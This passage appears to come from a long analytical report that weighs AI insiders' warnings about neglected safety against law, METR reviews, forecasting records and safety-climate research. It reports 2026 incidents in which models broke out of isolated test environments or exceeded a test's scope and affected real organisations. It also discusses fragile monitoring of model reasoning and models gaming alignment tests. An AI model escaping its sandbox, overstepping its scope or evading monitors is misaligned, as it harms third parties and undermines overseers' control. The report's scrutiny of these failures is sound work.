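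Both problems support the pace claim, but the report contains less about neglect. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is a prediction, and several had the impression that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. The models in question were still unreleased, which is consistent with the company being careful, but they may just not have been ready to sell.

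OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Neither reply contradicts the sources' main claim. Anthropic's first point is also a good objection to the proposal to reserve the strongest models for use inside the companies, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased.

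Anonymity protects the sources' jobs, equity and future employment, and it lets people with current knowledge speak before they resign. The reporter can confirm who they are and where they work, but readers can't. Readers also don't know how senior the sources are, how many work on safety, how much stock they own or whether ten of them are on the same team. Anonymous sources also don't lose reputation if their predictions turn out to be wrong.

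Some of the sources were outside the two companies. Even if 25 of them were current employees, they would be only about 0.3% of the combined staff, using the lower of the published headcounts (roughly 7,500). The claim about "many employees" is therefore based largely on the sources' impressions of their colleagues. Those impressions may be accurate, because people usually know what their colleagues argue about, but workers tend to talk most with those who share their views.

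The claim about hidden reasoning has the best outside support. Korbak and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, calling monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Korbak had worked on finding out why monitorability dropped in Astra-class models. These are named people with relevant jobs, and outsiders with access to the models could test what they say. By contrast, the one researcher Mills quotes at length is anonymous and predicted that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Hubinger and Marks had already expressed similar worries under their own names, so the anonymous account adds little.

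### What the law protects

Employees would have less need of anonymity if the law protected them when they spoke. As of December 2026, the protection specific to AI is patchy:

| Law | Status | Who could use it | What they could disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
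| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let others steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, Congress or a manager |
| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Applies from August 2026 | People who learn of a violation through their work | Violations of the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |

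Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* describes the federal bill as bipartisan and says it would fill critical gaps in current law. The bill does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, which partly meets the "Right to Warn" signers' 2024 request. Some companies have embraced the law and published whistleblowing policies, according to Transformer. A federal law overriding state AI rules could remove SB 53's protections, and AIWI is building a coalition to oppose such a law.

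Coxon would probably not have qualified for SB 53's special protection, because he worked on pretraining and not on managing safety risks. A broader California law protects any employee who reports suspected illegal conduct to the authorities or a manager, but much of what worried him was legal. METR is not on SB 53's list of recipients, so the act may not have covered Korbak's messages. He does not describe them as whistleblowing, since he says talking to METR was part of his job.

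Newspapers are not on SB 53's list either, so the sources who spoke to Axios had good reason to stay anonymous. EU law does protect some disclosures to the public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or when the public interest is in imminent danger. It is doubtful how much this would help an employee in San Francisco. Anthropic's staff gained another route when the company went public, because US law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. That could cover a false statement to investors about safety, though again only if the employee reports it to the government, Congress or a manager.

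These laws are most useful for assessing the claim that AI safety is neglected. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a safety employee who sees the company skip a test promised in its framework could report a violation. But an employee who thinks the company's safety budget is too small would usually have no violation to report, because none of the three laws sets a minimum for safety spending.

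## Checking the testimony against records and outside reviews

Legal protection helps employees speak, but readers still have to decide whether to believe them, and can check some of their claims against company documents, outside reviews and later events. Someone with access to internal records could investigate Leike's complaint about monitoring at OpenAI, or Marks's claim that no method reliably aligns AI models. Nobody can yet test Coxon's forecast of when people could lose control.

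### What METR found at Anthropic

When Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning, he pointed out that Anthropic rated the danger from present models as low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases that rating on eight claims about misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. These include claims that the models probably lack strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of it. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous report rated the danger as "very low."

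METR, the nonprofit that also examined OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, reviewed the internal version of this assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

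Their reason matters more than the rating, because a company that spent nothing on safety would still pose little risk if its models couldn't do much damage. Low risk due to limited capabilities isn't evidence that the company spends enough on safety, and it won't last if capabilities grow faster than safeguards improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to judge its monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the "Right to Warn" signers' point that outsiders know little about companies' protective measures.

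| Insider claim | What METR or Anthropic reported | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: present models pose little danger | METR agreed about the models of July 2026 | Yes |
| Marks: no method reliably aligns models | METR gave alignment training little credit for the low risk | Yes, indirectly |
| Leike: monitoring and security need much more effort | METR found weak monitoring, but at Anthropic, not OpenAI | In part |
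| Coxon: he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors | Anthropic disclosed several lapses, without blaming competition | Unclear |
| Axios's sources: the strongest internal models can't be safely released | METR's review covered earlier models | Untested |

The lapses are the best evidence of neglect at Anthropic, because the company had little reason to invent them. Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one case, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but is less useful for catching bad behavior. The blog post on the August report adds that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. These are all failures of procedure,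 but they could be honest mistakes. To link them to haste, we would need records of who knew about each problem and whether a deadline kept them from fixing it.

METR also checked Anthropic's public claim about the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was accurate but more reassuring than the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

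METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Days after the review, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The insiders who said AI research was speeding up were right on this point.

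METR (2026) had given a similarly mixed verdict in May on Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had based its conclusion that its models couldn't automate research partly on a survey of how people inside the company used them. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. Insiders' answers can evidently be unreliable even when their employer asks them about their own work.

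METR's independence is in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but neither vetoed nor redacted it. For a related November assessment of research speed, Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't check that assessment's conclusion.

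If friendship softened METR's judgment, that would be a reason to discount the "low" rating but not the criticism of monitoring. METR might also lean toward finding catastrophic risk because it exists to assess it, which would be a reason to discount the criticism instead.

Companies that let reviewers in expose more of their faults, so the longer list of known lapses at Anthropic doesn't mean that it is less careful than its rivals. METR included Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic in a pilot exercise, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers only one month.

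Future reviews could be more thorough. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its findings. Such a team could find out how much computing power safety researchers receive, or how often a test result delays a launch.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Access won't solve this problem. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to game the test. Both METR's "low" rating and Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction therefore rest heavily on judgment.

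### The incidents of 2026

Several AI models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, which gives readers some events to set against the warnings.

| Disclosed | Models | How they reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Several OpenAI models | They broke out of an isolated test environment |
| July 30 | Anthropic models, in three incidents | A partner's test environment was misconfigured |
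| August 4 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed access |
| September 9 | An early Claude Opus 4.6, in January | A misconfigured environment from the same partner |

Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It found six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. For the British tests, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's scope and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The two rates aren't comparable, because the institute gave the model internet access and a single kind of hacking challenge, while the 141,006 runs include many in which the model may never have gone online.

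Misconfiguration can't account for what Mythos 5 did in the British tests when the institute had deliberately switched the internet on. Anthropic had told Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", in a letter it later walked back. That explanation has some force for the four incidents with misconfigured environments, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. In all of Anthropic's incidents, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect its released products, so the results probably overstate how often customers would see such behavior.

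The January incident fits Leike's complaint about monitoring best, although he was writing about another company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

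A company that neglects monitoring is likely to have a failure that comes to light months later, partly by luck. A careful company that runs more than a hundred thousand tests is also fairly likely to have one, so such a failure is evidence of neglect, but probably weak evidence. Coxon and Robinson spoke after the July disclosures, so their warnings can't count as successful predictions. Robinson cited the Hugging Face breach, so counting both the breach and his alarm about it would count some of the same evidence twice.

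The companies did respond. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety. Anthropic then published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on August 31. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) describes the changes as real-time monitoring, stronger isolation of test environments and stricter controls on training.

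The slowdowns are evidence that these companies don't always put speed first. But they came after the failures, which is the pattern Robinson criticized. How much the companies gave up depends on how long the slowdowns lasted and how much computing power sat idle, and neither figure appears to be public.

It is also hard to generalize from two companies. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other laboratories to search their own records. A laboratory that has reported nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

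Changes in written policy are better evidence of competitive pressure than accidents are. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to unilaterally slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change fits Coxon's prediction that a company under pressure to race will cut corners, though Anthropic might reply that pausing alone would have hurt the company without making the world safer.

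Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model, backing California's SB 53 and aggressively filtering requests about biology. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make expensive sacrifices for safety and still do too little. Nobody has put a price on the items in either list, so they can't be added up.

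### Counting papers, people and money

Counts of safety effort are easier to find for research than for company practice. The most quoted figure, that about 2% of AI research concerns safety, comes from *The State of Global AI Safety Research*, a 2024 analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. The analysis covers papers from 2017 to 2022, ending at about the time ChatGPT appeared. People still quote the figure as if it were current.

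A count of safety papers depends on how safety is defined. Research that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, so someone has to decide whether it counts as safety research. The count also gives a student's short paper the same weight as an expensive experiment, and it misses work that companies don't publish.

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. That is roughly a third of the lower published headcount for Anthropic alone. But it is hard to say who belongs in the count, since an engineer who secures a company's servers against theft reduces risk but isn't called a safety researcher.

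The budget figures are the least certain. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with AI help, argues that spending should be more than a thousand times higher (an "OOM" is an order of magnitude). Its low estimate of optimal US spending is $290 billion a year, so a thousandfold shortfall implies actual spending below $290 million.

If each company researcher cost $1 million a year in pay and computing power, a figure used only for illustration, 290 of them would account for the whole estimate. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether it includes work inside companies. Public figures for that work are rare, and the best known, 20% of OpenAI's computing power, is the share the company promised rather than a measure of what it used.

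Even an accurate 2% figure wouldn't prove a shortfall, because the optimum depends on the harm at stake and how well safety work prevents it, and a share of spending measures neither. In the worked model at the start, the social optimum was $7.8 billion. If total AI spending were $200 billion, a 2% share would be $4 billion, about half the optimum. If the total were $1 trillion, it would be $20 billion, more than twice the optimum.

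Safety's share of spending can also fall without any new neglect. If a company doubles its spending on capabilities and keeps its safety budget the same, the safety share roughly halves. More capable models may be more dangerous, which would raise the optimal safety budget, but not necessarily in proportion. In the worked model, doubling the expected harm raises the optimum by only about $1.4 billion.

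Cheap and effective safety work that nobody has done would be stronger evidence that safety is underprioritized than a low share of resources would be. The misconfigured test environments may be an example, since checking for an internet connection before a hacking test should cost very little. A long list of such omissions would be good evidence that an extra dollar spent on safety would prevent more than a dollar of harm.

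### An economic estimate of optimal spending

Jones tried to calculate the optimum directly. The simplest version of the calculation needs only a few inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a life | $10 million | What US policymakers use |
| Risk of death from AI | 1% | Illustrative, in view of what experts believe |
| Period | 20 years | Assumption |
| Effectiveness of spending | Varies | Assumption |

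Removing the risk would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is the value of a life multiplied by the risk. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of US output per person. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. The full model produces a lower figure, at least 1% in most scenarios, with no weight given to the welfare of future generations.

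Jones supports the result by comparing AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when, by his estimate, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He writes that many experts believe AI poses at least that large a risk over the next decade, in which case a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. The comparison assumes that the pandemic response was worth its cost, which people still dispute.

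The paper takes its value of a life from outside the AI debate, but its risk figures come from within it. In slides on the paper, Jones names Hinton, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, the last three of whom run frontier AI companies, among the experts who have highlighted the risks. A column in the newspaper DT Next describes the extinction figures Jones gathered as "estimates, or guesstimates".

The simple calculation's answer is proportional to the risk, so any error in the risk carries over in full. A risk of 0.1% would justify spending 0.5% of GDP a year, and a risk of 5%, the median that AI Impacts respondents gave for an extremely bad long-run outcome, would justify 25%. Hubinger's 10% within ten years would justify more than the whole of GDP. Nobody could pay that, so the simple method must break down before this point. The $10 million value reflects what people will pay to avoid small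 risks, and they couldn't afford the same rate for large ones.

Jones's estimate can't independently confirm the view of the 70% of researchers who want more safety research, because the calculation uses some of the same opinion that produced their answer. The estimate is still useful because it turns a vague "more" into an amount that people can dispute, and it shows which assumption matters most. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million can enter that number and get an optimum close to zero.

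Expert opinion would be difficult to replace with data. Incidents like those of 2026 could eventually provide a rate of minor failures, but estimating the probability of extinction from that rate would again require judgment, and insiders would probably be asked for it.

### How well insiders have predicted

The estimates depend on forecasts, so the forecasters' past results matter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

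| What they predicted | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
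| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers' forecast for mathematics was about 28 years too late. It comes from the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, so at least some results from that round are now public. People who expected such slow progress may also have thought that safety research had decades to catch up. If they had expected faster progress, more of them might have said that safety should be a higher priority.

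Other results are less one-sided. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, they were 20 points too low. Todd's list also overstates the number of separate mistakes, because several had the same cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and forecasters who expected it to end were wrong about many benchmarks at once. If progress had stalled, the same company leaders would have looked much worse.

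Leaders also have advantages unrelated to good judgment. They see unreleased models, and they can help make their own forecasts come true by deciding when to release them. Even so, their record makes it less likely that talk of rapid progress is mostly salesmanship. When someone inside a frontier company says that models will soon be much more capable, outsiders should take it seriously and allow for some delay.

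A good record of predicting how fast AI will improve doesn't carry over to predictions about safety. Forecasters can check their predictions of FrontierMath scores within months, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Predicting what a model can do is evidently a different task from predicting its effects on the world.

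Expertise in a danger may not help much with forecasting it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered only the near term, so the result doesn't establish which group is better at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

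Coxon thought a loss of control was possible by the end of 2027. Todd's rule of thumb would put it between then and the autumn of 2030. But the rule is based on company leaders' forecasts of AI progress, so it may not apply to a researcher's prediction about loss of control. Insiders could build a track record on safety by forecasting events that can be checked soon, such as how many times their company's models will break into outside systems in the next year.

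## Which biases matter, and how far opinion can stand in for a measurement

People who forecast AI progress well can still give a biased account of safety, depending on what they stand to lose, whom they talk to and how they came to speak. In the table, an upward bias makes safety look more underprioritized than it is, and a downward bias makes it look less so.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main upward bias | Main downward bias | What someone could check |
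|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: AI Impacts, 2023 | Spending, on research only | "More" has no stated cost | Answers predate three years of AI progress | Who responded |
| Survey: O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | None directly | Worried people may respond more often | Each person could name only one worry | How the team sorted the answers |
| Resignation: Leike, 2024 | Spending and neglect at OpenAI | He led the team that wanted more chips | Exit agreements that punished criticism | Computing power delivered, against the promised 20% |
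| Open letter: "Right to Warn", 2024 | None directly | Critics chose themselves | Fear and confidentiality | The exit agreements |
| Sworn testimony: Campbell, 2026 | Neglect, in one case | Lawyers chose witnesses to win a lawsuit | The case was not about safety | Dates of the release and the safety review |
| Resignation and replies: Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, 2026 | Pace | Shared employer and outlook | Jobs and equity at stake | Very little before the forecasts fall due |
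| Resignation: Robinson, 2026 | Neglect and pace | A recent, vivid incident | Confidentiality | Test dates and launch delays |
| Open letter: *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Pace, conditionally | Employers approved of signing | Many who agreed may not have signed | Signers and headcounts |
| Dismissed staff: Korbak, Wang, Balesni, 2026 | Neglect, weakly | A grievance | Confidentiality | Logs, messages and written policies |
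| Anonymous accounts: Axios's sources, 2026 | Pace | Like-minded colleagues | Fear of dismissal | Tests of the models by outsiders |

The biases can't be added up into a net bias, because nobody knows how large most of them are, but they do differ by claim. Fear of speaking out mostly causes neglect to be underreported, while leaving out the price mostly inflates support for more spending. Warnings about pace could be overstated or understated, because colleagues repeat one another's fears but also own shares that give them a reason to say nothing. Unfortunately, people are most afraid to make the claim of neglect, which records could settle most easily.

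### What researchers know and what they want

AI researchers know more than most people about how AI systems fail and which research might help, but they have no special knowledge of what society would lose by slowing AI down, such as earlier access to new medicines. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the truth about AI's future. They also cite work in the sociology of technology that predicts the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed.

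Researchers would ask for too much safety if they underrated the benefits it might delay, but they seem to rate AI's benefits highly. O'Donovan's team found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries. Still, people who expect this much from AI are unlikely to overlook the benefits lost to delay. They may even overestimate that loss and ask for too little safety.

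Grace gives a different defense in AI Impacts' FAQ. She argues that any policy on AI rests on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. She accepts that the forecasts are rough and thinks they call for more careful analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers. This is a good reason to ask researchers about risk, but a weaker reason to rely on them for priorities, because economists and doctors may know more about what the money could do elsewhere.

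Specialists in most fields want more money for their own. In a 2009 Pew Research Center survey, a large majority of American scientists called the lack of funding for basic research a serious obstacle, and AI researchers are probably no different. But few of the people who answered the AI Impacts surveys specialize in safety. For the others, new money for safety research could bring grants or compete with those they already have.

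Respondents also give up nothing by answering "more", and some would say it about any worthwhile research. If researchers were equally prone to this in 2016 and 2023, the habit can explain at most the 49% who wanted higher priority in 2016. At least 21 of the 70 percentage points in 2023 must then have another cause, such as the progress of AI, though sampling error could move the 21 by about eight points either way. The argument fails if supporting safety became more respectable between the two surveys and people gave the answer they thought others expected.

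A comparison would help, such as asking the same researchers whether society should give higher priority to battery research, or asking cancer researchers the same question about cancer research. If 65% of AI researchers also wanted higher priority for battery research, the 70% who wanted it for safety would be very weak evidence that safety is underprioritized.

### Equity, careers and alarm

Many employees of AI companies own shares that gain value when the company launches products quickly. Equity discourages criticism mainly because employees who lose their jobs forfeit stock that hasn't vested. Suppose an employee has $5 million of vested stock and will receive another $2 million by staying. One person's complaint will seldom lower the share price by even 1%, which would cost the employee $50,000 of the vested stock. Losing the job before the rest vests would cost $2 million, 40 times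 as much. Equity should therefore discourage criticism from current staff more than from people who have left with their shares.

A financial stake in a company may also affect what people believe. Someone whose wealth depends on the company has a reason to find its safety work adequate, and an anonymous survey would not remove that bias. On the other hand, a shareholder wants the company to avoid scandals. But shares can't fall below zero, so an employee who owns them bears only a small part of the largest harms, as the company does.

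Safety specialists have the opposite incentive. Alarm brings money and status to their teams, and donations to nonprofits that work on the same risks. But research on corporate fraud offers some evidence that insiders lose by raising an alarm. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result. Employees stayed unnamed in 45% of the cases they exposed. In a 2010 summary of the study, the economists conclude that employees seem to "lose outright" by blowing the whistle.

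The main exception is fraud against the US government, where a person who provides relevant information can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, successful claimants collected an average of $46.7 million. Such rewards are more likely in healthcare, because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. According to the 2010 summary, healthcare also shows that rewards need not lead to too many frivolous suits.

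Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. If the same is true in AI, laws such as California's SB 53 may bring out fewer reports of neglect than lawmakers hope.

This evidence is a fairly good reason to doubt that people who quit or speak under their own names are profiteering, since they probably lose by doing so. It is a weaker reason to doubt it of organizations that depend on public concern, because they can gain from alarm for years without anyone giving up a job. Fraud whistleblowers also receive rewards only if the government recovers money, which requires evidence, while people can raise money on a forecast of extinction without having to prove it.

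### Ten witnesses or one

Agreement based on insiders' testimony adds no new evidence about the risk, though news reports often present it as if it did. *'Gambling with our lives'*, for example, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development because "the very people building this technology admit" the danger. Sanders was relying on what the insiders had said, so his agreement adds only political weight.

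Suppose a public resignation over safety is 90% likely at a company that neglects safety and 60% likely at one that does not. The likelihood ratio is then 90/60, or 1.5, so a reader who starts at even odds ends at 3 to 2, a 60% probability of neglect.

Ten independent resignations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and raise the probability from 50% to 98%. But if nine of the ten people resigned only because they believed what the first told them, the resignations count as one piece of evidence and raise the probability only to 60%.

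In most real cases, witnesses' opinions partly overlap. Survey statisticians' formula for respondents who resemble one another, such as pupils at the same school, gives a rough idea of the effect. If ρ is the correlation between the witnesses' opinions, from 0 to 1, then n witnesses count as about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Overlap between ten witnesses (ρ) | Worth this many independent ones | Probability of neglect |
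|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |

Even slight overlap removes nearly half the evidence. Nobody has measured ρ for AI insiders, but it is surely well above zero for colleagues such as Hubinger and Marks.

A year without a resignation is also evidence. With the same numbers, it is 10% likely at the neglectful company and 40% likely at the careful one, so it would lower the probability of neglect from 50% to 20%. This holds only if people feel free to speak. If a threat to their equity cuts the chance of a resignation to 20% at the neglectful company and 10% at the careful one, a resignation doubles the odds of neglect, but a year without one lowers the probability only to 47%. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have had this effect, so the lack of public complaints before 2024 is weak evidence about its safety work.

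Leaving out the people who stayed can reverse the result. If the percentages apply to each of 15 people and ten of them resign, the probability of neglect is about 5%, compared with 98% if the five who stayed are ignored. It falls because a neglectful company would be expected to lose 13 or 14 of the 15, and a careful one about nine. The example is extreme because the assumed resignation rates are so high.

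### Whether workers' warnings predict accidents

Other industries have long had workers who say their employer neglects safety. Psychologists study this through "safety climate", employees' perceptions of their workplace's safety policies, procedures and practices. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) combined 90 studies of workplace safety in settings including steel mills, hospitals, offshore oil platforms and a nuclear plant. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined studies that related climate ratings to injuries, and separated injuries that happened before the rating from those that happened after it.

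In the table, a negative correlation means that better ratings go with fewer accidents. Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 a perfect one.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's rating and accidents | −0.14 | Christian and colleagues |
| A group's average rating and accidents | −0.39 | Christian and colleagues |
| A group's rating and later injuries | −0.24 | Beus and colleagues |
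| Earlier injuries and a group's later rating | −0.29 | Beus and colleagues |
| A group's rating of management's commitment to safety and later injuries | −0.30 | Beus and colleagues |

Workers' ratings predict injuries only modestly. With a correlation of −0.24, a workplace rated below average has roughly a 58% chance of an above-average injury rate, compared with 42% for one rated above average.

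A group's average opinion is more informative than one member's, probably because personal quirks cancel out and a group can compare more accidents. Surveys of whole teams should therefore be better evidence about AI companies than individual resignations.

Accidents also shape opinions. Ratings correlate slightly more strongly with past injuries than with future ones, and most of the studies that Christian and colleagues combined collected ratings and injury data at about the same time. Part of the −0.39 may therefore come from workers who rated their employer lower after an accident. Coxon and Robinson spoke within months of the breach at Hugging Face, so their complaints may partly be a response to known failures.

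Beus and colleagues found that management's commitment to safety was the only aspect of safety climate that predicted later injuries consistently across workplaces. This result is more surprising, because complaints about management's commitment sound vague. Leike made such a complaint when he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." His remark would be stronger evidence if most of OpenAI's staff had agreed with it in an anonymous survey.

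One reason not to rely on these numbers for catastrophic risks from AI is that the injuries were mostly minor. When Beus's team looked only at injuries serious enough to report to the American regulator, the correlation with earlier ratings was −0.08, though this came from only two small samples. Ratings also predicted injuries less well over longer periods. In addition, Beus's team cites a US government audit that suggested workers may leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported. If people at the worst workplaces are the most afraid to report injuries, the true relationship is stronger than the measured one.

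A correlation also only shows how workplaces compare with one another. The AI company with the best ratings could still do less for safety than is socially optimal.

### The Challenger launch and the warnings nobody remembers

Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers gave a much more specific warning than a poor safety rating. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters and let hot gas escape. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The next day, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

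Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that investigated the disaster that he had been asked to quantify his concern and could not. He knew that colder was worse but not how much worse. His case shows that a warning can be right and important without a number. But he and his colleagues named a part, a temperature and a launch, and waiting for a warmer day would have been a small sacrifice. Among the AI testimony, Campbell's account of the early Bing release is about as specific, though she did not think that model was a huge risk. Coxon warned of much greater harm, but he named neither a fault nor a way to fix it that would require little sacrifice.

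Because Challenger broke apart, people remember the engineers who objected to the launch. If it had landed safely, few would know that anyone had objected. Similarly, hardly anyone remembers the engineer in Newport's story, whose prediction of runaway self-improvement failed.

Warnings can look more reliable than they are when only those that came before disasters are remembered. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 launches end in disaster, and that engineers object before nine of those 10 and before 99 of the 990 safe ones. People who studied only the disasters would find nine ignored warnings and one disaster without a warning, and might conclude that objections are almost always right. But only nine of the 108 objections, or 8%, came before a disaster.

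Still, an objection raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 8%, which easily justifies waiting a few days. Past false alarms are a poor reason to ignore a warning that is easy to check. They are a better reason when the proposed remedy is a several-year ban on improving AI, although the possible harm is also far greater.

### Frauds that never come to light

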